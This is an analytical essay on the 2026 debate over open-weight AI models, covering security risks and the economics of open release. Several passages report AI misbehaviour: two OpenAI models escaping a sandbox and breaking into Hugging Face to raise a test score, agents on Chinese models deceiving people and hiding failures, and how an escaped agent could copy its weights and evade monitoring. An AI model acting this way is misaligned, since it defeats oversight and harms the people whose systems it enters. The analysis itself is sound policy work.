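In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some US officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies and organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI, which had joined late.

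The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think open release makes the world safer overall. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect attacks and practise against them. Open weights also let many researchers find faults and develop safeguards. And if everyone relied on a few closed models, a single breach or hidden fault could affect many people.

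Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

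His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, showed that a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to use the results to decide whether openness adds risk.

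The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both accept that nobody can recall open weights, and neither wants to ban them. They differ over what to assume when the evidence is incomplete. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" until someone demonstrates harm, while Amodei wants evidence about harm before release. Whether an open model helps defenders or attackers more depends on what is being attacked.

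### Cyberattacks

The letter's argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Defenders also have better access to their own systems, can examine software before it goes on sale, and can layer protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. But attackers may need only one unprotected flaw.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that would improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had been testing them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they escaped and reached the internet. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the breach, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

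*How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) presents the incident as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The incident supports two of the letter's claims, because closed models caused the breach and an open one helped the defender. But we should judge a defensive benefit as we would a risk, by asking what would have happened otherwise. Hugging Face might have managed with another tool, and we can learn little from one company's experience about hospitals or small firms with no security staff.

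In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this. They also doubted that providers of closed models could reliably spot misuse, because a security tester and a hacker may ask for the same thing. In making this judgment, they assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

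Hackers have since adopted open-weight models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, according to the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, groups linked to the Chinese government more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine work and write malicious software. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used, and other changes may have contributed to the increase.

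A cheaper, weaker model may add more risk than the best one available. According to TeamT5, hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, adaptable and fairly capable, with few safeguards against hacking. The researchers had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. K3's safeguards can't explain the lack of incidents, since UK AISI and CAISI found that they did not stop it from attempting attacks. But K3's weights had been public for about a month at most, so incidents could still follow.

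The hackers also used closed American models. One firm that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT about decrypting a stolen database of messages, and another group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company. A release adds little to the risk from attackers who can already get the same help from a closed model. It adds more if the closed model's provider would have blocked them, or if they could not have afforded that model.

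One well-documented operation suggests that the models of mid-2026 saved attackers time without making them much more successful. Researchers at Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, discovered the operation because the hacker's AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes how the hacker sent instructions over Telegram and an agent running on DeepSeek then worked alone.

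The agent downloaded published attack code for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 servers to check. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because a necessary setting was off. The agent then turned to n8n, another piece of business software, and picked out an old version that lacked two security fixes. It chose targets in minutes, which the researchers considered hundreds of hours of work.

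None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. The agent's failures are only partly reassuring, because a faster search lets an attacker try many more targets, and later models may succeed more often. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and found that it refused none of the offensive tasks and completed some long attacks.

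The letter's argument therefore holds best for organisations that can act on what a model finds. A software company with its own security team may gain more from GLM-5.3 than it loses. A small business that runs an old version of n8n and installs updates late gets most of the added danger and little of the benefit.

### Biological and other weapons

Fixing a weakness after finding it takes much longer in biology than in software. A software company can write a fix and send it to users within days or weeks. A vaccine needs laboratory work, trials, factories and distribution, and a model can't do most of that. Giving the same model to attackers and defenders could therefore help the attackers sooner, as Amodei fears. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

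Defenders in this field are also easier to identify than those in cybersecurity. Almost any organisation with a computer has to defend itself against hackers, so a developer can't vet them all. Far fewer people design vaccines or track outbreaks, and many work for known institutions. A developer could vet them for access to a complete model and leave the dangerous knowledge out of the published weights. The claim that defenders need open access is therefore weaker here.

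The evidence that models help attackers has grown, but it is indirect. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Some closed models outperformed virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

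Critics reply that anyone could find such information with a search engine. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, tested this objection and reported the results in CTC Sentinel (2026). His team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. For each request, the team also ran the web searches a competent person might try and compared the results with the model's answer. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on, including for explosives.

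This comes close to directly measuring marginal risk against a world with search engines but no AI. It doesn't measure how much risk open release adds beyond that of closed models. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best at withholding help, so closed models did not have a clear advantage. However, two open models complied with 89% and 100% of requests after other people had removed their safeguards. A closed provider wouldn't normally offer customers a model with its safeguards removed.

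An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, practical skill and time to make a weapon, and people can intervene at each stage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for relying more on such controls outside the model, for example by having sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA watch for dangerous purchases. These controls apply whichever model an attacker uses, including models that are already public. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-assisted threats.

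Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI tool gave operational help, and these cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers at least 11 tools and doesn't isolate the effect of open weights. It also doesn't show that the victims would have lived if the attackers hadn't had AI.

The case for caution in biology depends more on the size of the possible harm than on past incidents. If the harm from a dangerous release in the earlier example were 20,000 instead of 200, a perfect test would be worth running whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A developer could reasonably think a pandemic very unlikely and still have good reason to test its model thoroughly before publishing it.

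### Synthetic abuse imagery

Open image generators have already added a good deal of harm. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with older ways of making sexual images of people without their consent, and called the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop took skill, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with a cruder technique. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share it, so that others can make such images with no expertise. Providers of closed generators can block these requests, but users of open ones can easily get around any safeguards.

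The letter's argument about defenders hardly applies to these images. A company can use a hacking model to find flaws in its own systems, but having the same image generator doesn't protect a person from someone who makes fake pictures of them. Researchers can use open models to build better detectors, but a detector can only help remove an image that already exists, and it does nothing about copies that people share in private.

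Kapoor and colleagues think it would work better to target the sites where people share images and specially adapted models. Groups such as Stop NCII coordinate the removal of known images from several platforms, but their work doesn't reach anonymous or encrypted services. Trying to remove the general-purpose models is hopeless because many run on a laptop or even a phone. The number of synthetic child abuse images could also overwhelm the police who have to investigate them.

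A rising baseline can also mislead in this field. The old models remain available, so another image generator of the same quality might add almost no harm, and its developer could truthfully report a low marginal risk. Yet the total harm is large, and earlier open releases caused much of it. To judge whether openness was a mistake in this field, a developer has to compare today's situation with the one before the first release.

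### Loss of control

So far, the danger has come from people who misuse a model. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't regain control. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework for open-weight models because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models.

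*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. Closed companies plan to keep control by training their models carefully, monitoring them and restricting who can use them. Someone who runs an open-weight model can ignore all of this. Even if every closed company succeeded, many other people would still be running powerful models with few precautions, and the post concludes that there is essentially no plan for dealing with this.

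Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has answered an earlier version of the argument. He expects that by the time open models become dangerous, closed models will be so far ahead that their owners could detect and stop most threats. The LessWrong writer replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which governments could not agree on in time and might be wrong to introduce. Kokotajlo's answer also depends on a large gap in ability, which a lag of a few months would produce only if AI were improving extremely fast.

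The recorded incidents support Tse and colleagues' view. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed models. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. But there was no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control on their own, as some American models had.

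That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody monitors most self-hosted models. A company like OpenAI can notice an escape during its own tests and face pressure to disclose it. Someone running an open-weight model at home or in a rented data centre may not notice an escape, or may not want to report it.

Open weights would also make an escape harder to end. To run elsewhere, a closed model would have to steal its own weights, but an agent built on an open-weight model could download another copy. It would still need a machine to run on, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs an expensive one, whose owner might notice. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that when many applications depend on one open model, they share its faults, including any ability to fool monitoring. A dangerous tendency could therefore appear in many places at once, and no single company could fix it.

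The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tse and colleagues describe the evidence so far, while the LessWrong writer describes what would happen if an open model became capable and willing enough to escape. The lack of incidents suggests that today's models add little of this risk, but it is a poor reason to publish a much more capable model without testing for that risk.

### Who benefits from caution

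Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect that the companies warn about open models to protect their business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, is among those who call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape safety rules to keep competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Free weights do compete with the access that closed companies sell. Anthropic's refusal to sign the July letter added to the suspicion.

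Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield companies like his from competition, but said this "has never been my goal". He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also wants the testing requirement to cover Anthropic's own models and to exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models showed the need for a national system to evaluate new models quickly, and was not an argument against openness.

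The other side has financial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the large companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. These motives are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't make either argument wrong.

Amodei's answer could still favor closed models. If testers judge an open model by the worst version someone could make of it, as Tse and colleagues recommend, it could fail a test that a closed model with the same underlying abilities would pass. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but it would give closed companies an advantage that no open developer could match. Much therefore depends on who designs the test and where they set the limit.

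## How open release shifts advantage among AI developers

A developer that publishes the weights of a strong model makes it harder for others to charge high prices for similar models. Hosting companies and chipmakers gain because they sell what people need to run the model. The developer gains users but gives up the sole right to sell its model, so it has to find other ways to earn money. Companies with closed models have kept growing, but an open competitor a few months behind limits how long they can charge extra for a new model and how much they can slow down without losing their lead.

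### A buyer's choice

In AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 where both always succeeded. On harder work, suppose Opus succeeds 80% of the time and GLM 70%. If a finished task is worth *V* dollars to the buyer, one attempt brings an average gain of:

closed model = 0.8*V* − 15.17

open model = 0.7*V* − 6.12

The closed model is the better choice when 0.1*V* is greater than 9.05, which means a finished task has to be worth more than about $90. If the success rates were only 5 points apart, the task would have to be worth more than $181. If each failure also costs the buyer *F* dollars, the sum of *V* and *F* has to exceed about $90, so a $30 task can justify the closed model if a botched attempt would cost $70 to fix.

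GLM-5.2 also limits what Anthropic can charge people who never use GLM. Without an alternative, a buyer with a $50 task would pay up to $40 for Opus's 80% chance of success. With GLM, the same buyer would gain $28.88 on average, so they would choose Opus only if it cost less than $11.12. For a $200 task, the limit falls from $160 to $26.12. At $15.17, Anthropic would lose the buyer with the $50 task but keep the one with the $200 task.

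Many buyers can try GLM first and send only its failures to Opus. Every task then costs $6.12, and the 30% that go on to Opus cost another $15.17, for an average of $10.67 a task. The success rate is at least 80%, because GLM either finishes a task that Opus could have finished or passes it to Opus. This is cheaper than using Opus alone if spotting GLM's failures costs less than $4.50 a task. A programmer can often spot them with automatic tests for almost nothing, while checking a contract takes a lawyer's time.

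Some companies already divide their work this way. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks. It also reports that, according to Coinbase's chief executive, the company halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM.

### What has happened to prices

The threat of customers switching to open models can lower prices even when few switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, including for customers who never moved to it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed competitors cut their prices measurably after each major open release. Prices were already falling fast, so some of those cuts would probably have happened without the open models.

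The same study measures market concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal-sized sellers to five.

Customers still pay much more for closed models. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers in which open-weight models cost 70–90% less than closed ones of equal ability. Yet *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace, finds that even very large price differences shift only part of the demand. Customers still use closed models for high-value tasks and use open ones for large volumes of lower-value work.

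Open weights don't guarantee a low price. DeepSeek-R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens at release, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, but Kimi K3 was not as cheap relative to closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests on several models. K3 cost $2,437, less than half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 at $5,631, but almost four times as much as xAI's closed Grok 4.5 at $640. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in the comparison and produced about twice as many tokens as the median model.

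### Other companies' computers

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies such as Moonshot can buy. A closed developer would have had to turn customers away until it got more chips. Moonshot published the weights a week later, which allowed companies with their own chips to serve the model.

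Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says open release can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which others have invested (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). For example, SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months later.

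Hosts also reach customers the developer could not. Amazon's cloud division has sold access to DeepSeek-R1 since early 2025, which suits businesses that already buy computing from Amazon and don't want to send data to a Chinese company. The model's MIT licence lets Amazon keep the revenue without paying DeepSeek, though DeepSeek does gain a larger audience.

A developer that relies on outside hosts has less control over what its customers get. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found that the same model varied sharply in quality, speed and price. Hosts that charged more were consistently faster, but their output was not reliably better. One deployment answered knowledge questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A customer of that host might well have blamed the model for those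 failures.

### Products built on Kimi

Outsiders can turn published weights into products that the original developer lacked the data or staff to build. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of text, most of it code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of its own tool. The reward also favoured quick answers to easy requests and penalised habits that annoy users, such as making to-do lists and not finishing them.

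The table shows Cursor's scores for Composer 2, the model it started from and two leading closed models of the time.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, which Cursor compiles from its own engineers' work. Cursor had trained the model for that kind of task, so the gain may not carry over to other programming. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for K2.5 in its own set-up, which would mean Composer 2 barely improved on it. But Cursor mainly needed a model that worked well in its own tool, and there Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 at a lower running cost. Cursor could now sell a cheaper model of its own alongside other developers' models.

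Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Xinhua's *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says Tenet completed about twice as many full legal tasks as K3. It also completed about 20% more specialised tasks such as drafting and negotiating contracts. The doubling may start from a low base, since most general-purpose models fully completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in Harvey's tests in May. If K3 was in that range, Tenet still fully completed fewer than one in five.

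Many more people adapt open models on a smaller scale. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. Most of these derivatives are probably minor adaptations that few people use.

The original developer doesn't automatically get any of this work back. K3's licence lets companies keep their modified versions private. Cursor published its training methods and some of its software, but Moonshot's competitors can use them as easily as Moonshot can. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents the choice as a trade-off between faster technical progress with outsiders' help and immediate income from licences. The developer gains most from openness when it can use outsiders' improvements in other products it sells.

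### Who gains when models are cheap

The programmer Joel Spolsky explained in a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*, why companies spend money on software they give away. Two products are complements if people use them together, such as flights to a city and hotel rooms there. When flights get cheaper, more people book hotel rooms. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be as cheap as possible.

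AI models are a complement to Nvidia's chips. A free model leaves its user with more money to spend on hardware, and self-hosting gives many more companies a reason to buy chips. Cloud companies benefit in a similar way because they rent out the hardware. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose main business is having the leading model, with Meta, which can also use a model to support its other businesses.

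Cheap models help a chipmaker only if people use them a lot more. If a model needs three quarters less computing for each task, demand for chips grows only if the number of tasks more than quadruples. In January 2025, after DeepSeek reported very low training costs for R1, investors doubted that usage would grow enough, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and 27. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the following eighteen months, as usage of both open and closed models grew.

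Kimi K3 affected some companies much more than others. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, shares in two Chinese developers of open models fell sharply, with Z.ai (which trades as Zhipu) losing 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6%. Futures that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet publicly listed, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent barely moved, although both companies also publish strong open models.

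Taboga's explanation is that K3 mostly threatened companies with little to sell except a model of similar quality. Until K3, Z.ai had the best open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent have cloud services, apps and long-standing customers, and a better free model can make some of these more valuable. The leading American companies have similar advantages, such as trusted contracts and products that are tiresome to replace. Companies also reported earnings in both periods, and fighting between the US and Iran resumed during the second, so nobody can say how much of each fall was due to the model.

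Bond prices are weaker evidence that investors expect open and closed models to have different effects. Björkegren examined 23 open and 24 closed releases and found that yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors might expect the gains from open models to spread to more companies, or expect those companies to borrow more to build their own systems. With so few releases, the pattern could also be due to other news around the same dates.

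### How Moonshot earns money

Moonshot AI sells subscriptions and API access, and the licence for its K3 model also gives it a way to earn money when other companies run the model on their own servers. The licence, published with the weights, lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, but sets two conditions for large businesses.

The first concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model and real control over its inputs, settings or training data. If a company in that business and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The limit counts all their revenue, not just revenue from K3. Companies that build K3 into a specific product don't count as providing such a service.

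The second condition requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, so a law firm could run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot. Harvey could sell a legal assistant based on K3 without the hosting agreement, but Amazon would have to negotiate before offering the model to its cloud customers.

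Willison points out that Kimi K2's licence contained only the naming rule. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call the new revenue threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to ask for a share of the revenue. Moonshot's need for contracts with American hosts could also give the US government more ways to intervene, because the government can block a business deal more easily than a download.

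Moonshot's prices have changed a great deal in little more than a year:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | $0.60 | $2.50 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed (October 2026) | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for comparison | $10 | $50 |

Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the Highspeed version is two to three times as fast. A developer can still charge for extras such as speed after publishing the weights, though hosts with better chips can offer speed too.

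When K2 came out, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* suspected Moonshot of dumping (selling abroad below cost to capture a market) but offered no evidence of its costs. The later price increase would fit that suspicion, but greater computing costs could account for most of it. K3.1 Pro's prices are three to four times as high as K2's, and it uses a little over three times as many parameters for each token (104 billion, compared with 32 billion).

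Hosts limit how much Moonshot can raise its prices. If Moonshot charged far more than its current $10 per million output tokens, a host with costs like Spheron's $6.65 could undercut it at a profit. Moonshot would then have to rely on its share of the host's revenue, and it can't ask for too large a share because hosts can switch to another open model.

K3's popularity may help Moonshot raise money before it makes a profit. After the model's release, the company was reportedly seeking a stock market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. In Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, Wei Shen of Counterpoint Research describes an open model as a powerful way to distribute a product but "not a complete business model". She says a listing could pay for the next round of training but can't provide lasting revenue.

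### Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia

Meta did more than any other large company to make open-weight models common. It published Llama weights through 2025, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. The complement argument can't explain this change, since Meta's other businesses would still benefit from cheap models. Meta may now see more value in selling access to a model, or in keeping rivals from copying it.

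OpenAI and Google publish some weights but keep their most capable models closed. Both signed the July 2026 letter, though they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI can use a modest open model like gpt-oss to attract developers who want to run a model themselves, and still sell a more capable closed one.

Mistral remains closer to the original approach. The French company published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in November 2026 and is promoting the model for work in finance, PYMNTS reports. Open models suit banks because many want to keep client data on their own machines.

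Nvidia has the simplest reason to publish models, since it is the leading seller of the chips used to run them. Its Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, converts recorded calls into text in 40 languages and needs only a single GPU. A bank can download the model for free but still needs the GPU to run it.

Xu and colleagues use a two-period economic model to study when openness pays. One developer sells a model to a customer that adapts it, as Cursor does, and a rival developer enters in the second period. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what the customer gains, such as ways of preparing data, also makes it easier to switch to the rival. The customer also learns the first model's quirks, which gives it a reason to stay.

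The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable this experience is:

| Value of experience with the first model | Openness | Fee | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Full | High | Customer switches to the rival |
| Medium | Restricted | High | Customer stays |
| High | Partial, but greater | Low | Customer stays |

In the last case, a law requiring full openness could backfire. The rival would become so easy to adopt that the developer could no longer keep its customers. The developer would then raise its fee in the first period instead of investing in the relationship, and customers would adapt the model less than before, even though it was more open. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model. Their analysis assumes that the developer can collect a fee for use, which is hard once anyone can download the weights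 under a permissive licence.

### The reward for leading

A developer pays for an advance before it knows how long its lead will last. Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to develop and brings in an extra $1 billion a month until a free model matches it. A ten-month lead yields a profit of $6 billion, a five-month lead yields $1 billion, and a three-month lead loses $1 billion. A company that expects a short lead could spend less on the next model, release it sooner, or keep it away from customers who might copy it.

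Open models have been catching up faster. According to SemiAnalysis, they took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable agent. But over this latest period, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the period before. At that pace, the two companies release nearly three models in the time an open model takes to match one.

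AI developers still benefit from leading. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by more than $65 billion after it released Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. Although Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' tests, SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic built around the model.

The faster releases are consistent with open followers pushing the leaders to hurry, and Taboga notes that American companies responded to K3 with a quick series of new products. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to hurry even without open models, because each could lose customers to the other within weeks. An open follower adds to that pressure mainly because both would lose more by delaying new releases.

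Open release can also keep weaker developers competing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) draws on earlier economic models in which companies watch each other's progress and those far behind become discouraged. A company that can start from K3's weights is much less far behind, so it has less reason to give up. The leader then has to keep investing to stay ahead of competitors that might otherwise have left.

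Some followers also distil the leader's model, training their own models on its answers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) considers a competitor that pays for the leader's answers and sells a cheaper, slightly worse model. As in the example of Opus and GLM, buyers who care most about quality stay with the leader. As the leader raises its price, the amount of distillation rises and then falls. When the leader's price is low, an increase makes the competitor invest in quality to win customers. When the price is high, the competitor can attract customers on price alone, so it distils less.

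Sen and colleagues examine two defences against distillation. If the leader can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty stops it, but users may then face a monopoly price. If it can't, the leader can distil its own model into a cheaper one and compete for the same customers. This preserves some competition but works only if the leader can produce the cheaper model at a low enough cost. A published model would make the first defence less useful against later copiers, because they could train on its answers without contacting the leader.

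Withholding a model protects it from copying more thoroughly. Elon Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research continues, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would lose the revenue from selling the model but could still use it for its own research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes such a gap between private and public models, and assumes that a model brings profit and risk only after release. The assumption about risk is doubtful, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

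### How much delay a lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that companies should slow down together because AI's growing ability to build better AI could outrun people's ability to control it. He believes that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

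Amodei also warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". This is true if the follower keeps up the leader's old speed. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month on some measure of ability, and the follower is six months, or 12 points, behind. If the leader slows to 1 point a month and the follower continues at 2, the follower catches up after a year. By then the leader has gained 12 points instead of 24, which puts it six months behind where it would have been. A complete halt would cause the same delay, but the follower would catch up in six months.

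Under that assumption, no slowdown, however gentle, can delay development by more than the length of the lead. Estimates put the lead in general ability at four to six months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. He would need either a much larger lead or an agreement that includes China.

The follower might slow down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's, so it distinguishes the follower's lag from the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. If the follower in the example slowed to 1.5 points a month because it had less to copy, it would need two years to draw level with the half-speed leader. By then, the leader would have put off a year of progress, despite starting with only a six-month lead.

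Open weights make this less likely, because a Chinese developer could still learn from the models other Chinese developers publish. They also create a commercial problem for American companies that agree to slow down together. Amodei argues that developers can coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. That is plausible for competition among the companies in the agreement, but Moonshot would not be one of them. As Moonshot's models approached theirs in capability, companies selling closed models would have to cut their prices or lose customers, possibly well before any Chinese model took the lead.

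In a December 2026 reply published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asks how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down. People in Washington told her that the US would feel more comfortable doing so if it were further ahead, but none could say how far. She suspects that, in practice, they always want a larger lead. If so, "get ahead first" could serve as a permanent argument against slowing down.

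Qian thinks fear of China rests partly on advantages that would not help it catch up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She also treats the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as separate from frontier ability, since a model can have many users abroad without giving its developer the means to build a better one.

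If Qian is right about chips, Chinese developers could not speed up much while American ones slowed down, and might not even maintain their present pace. The US would then have more room to slow down than the lag in months suggests. Amodei also relies on the chip shortage, since he wants to keep democracies' lead as large as possible. Anthropic likewise calls computing power the most important ingredient of that lead. They disagree more about whether the US lead is already large enough to begin slowing down.

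The methods for widening the lead also differ in their effect on safety. Stricter chip controls would slow the follower and let the leader take its time. Qian notes that people also propose speeding up American AI development, including by having AI improve AI. This would bring forward the danger that Amodei wants time to prepare for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi similarly complains that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, and Zvi accepts that it sometimes has.

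Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leadership dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". American companies could still slow down by themselves for as long as their lead lasted. They would first have to decide how small a lead they could accept, which is Qian's question. For instance, they could agree to speed up again if the best Chinese model came within two months of theirs.

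## Why Chinese developers publish their weights, and who uses them

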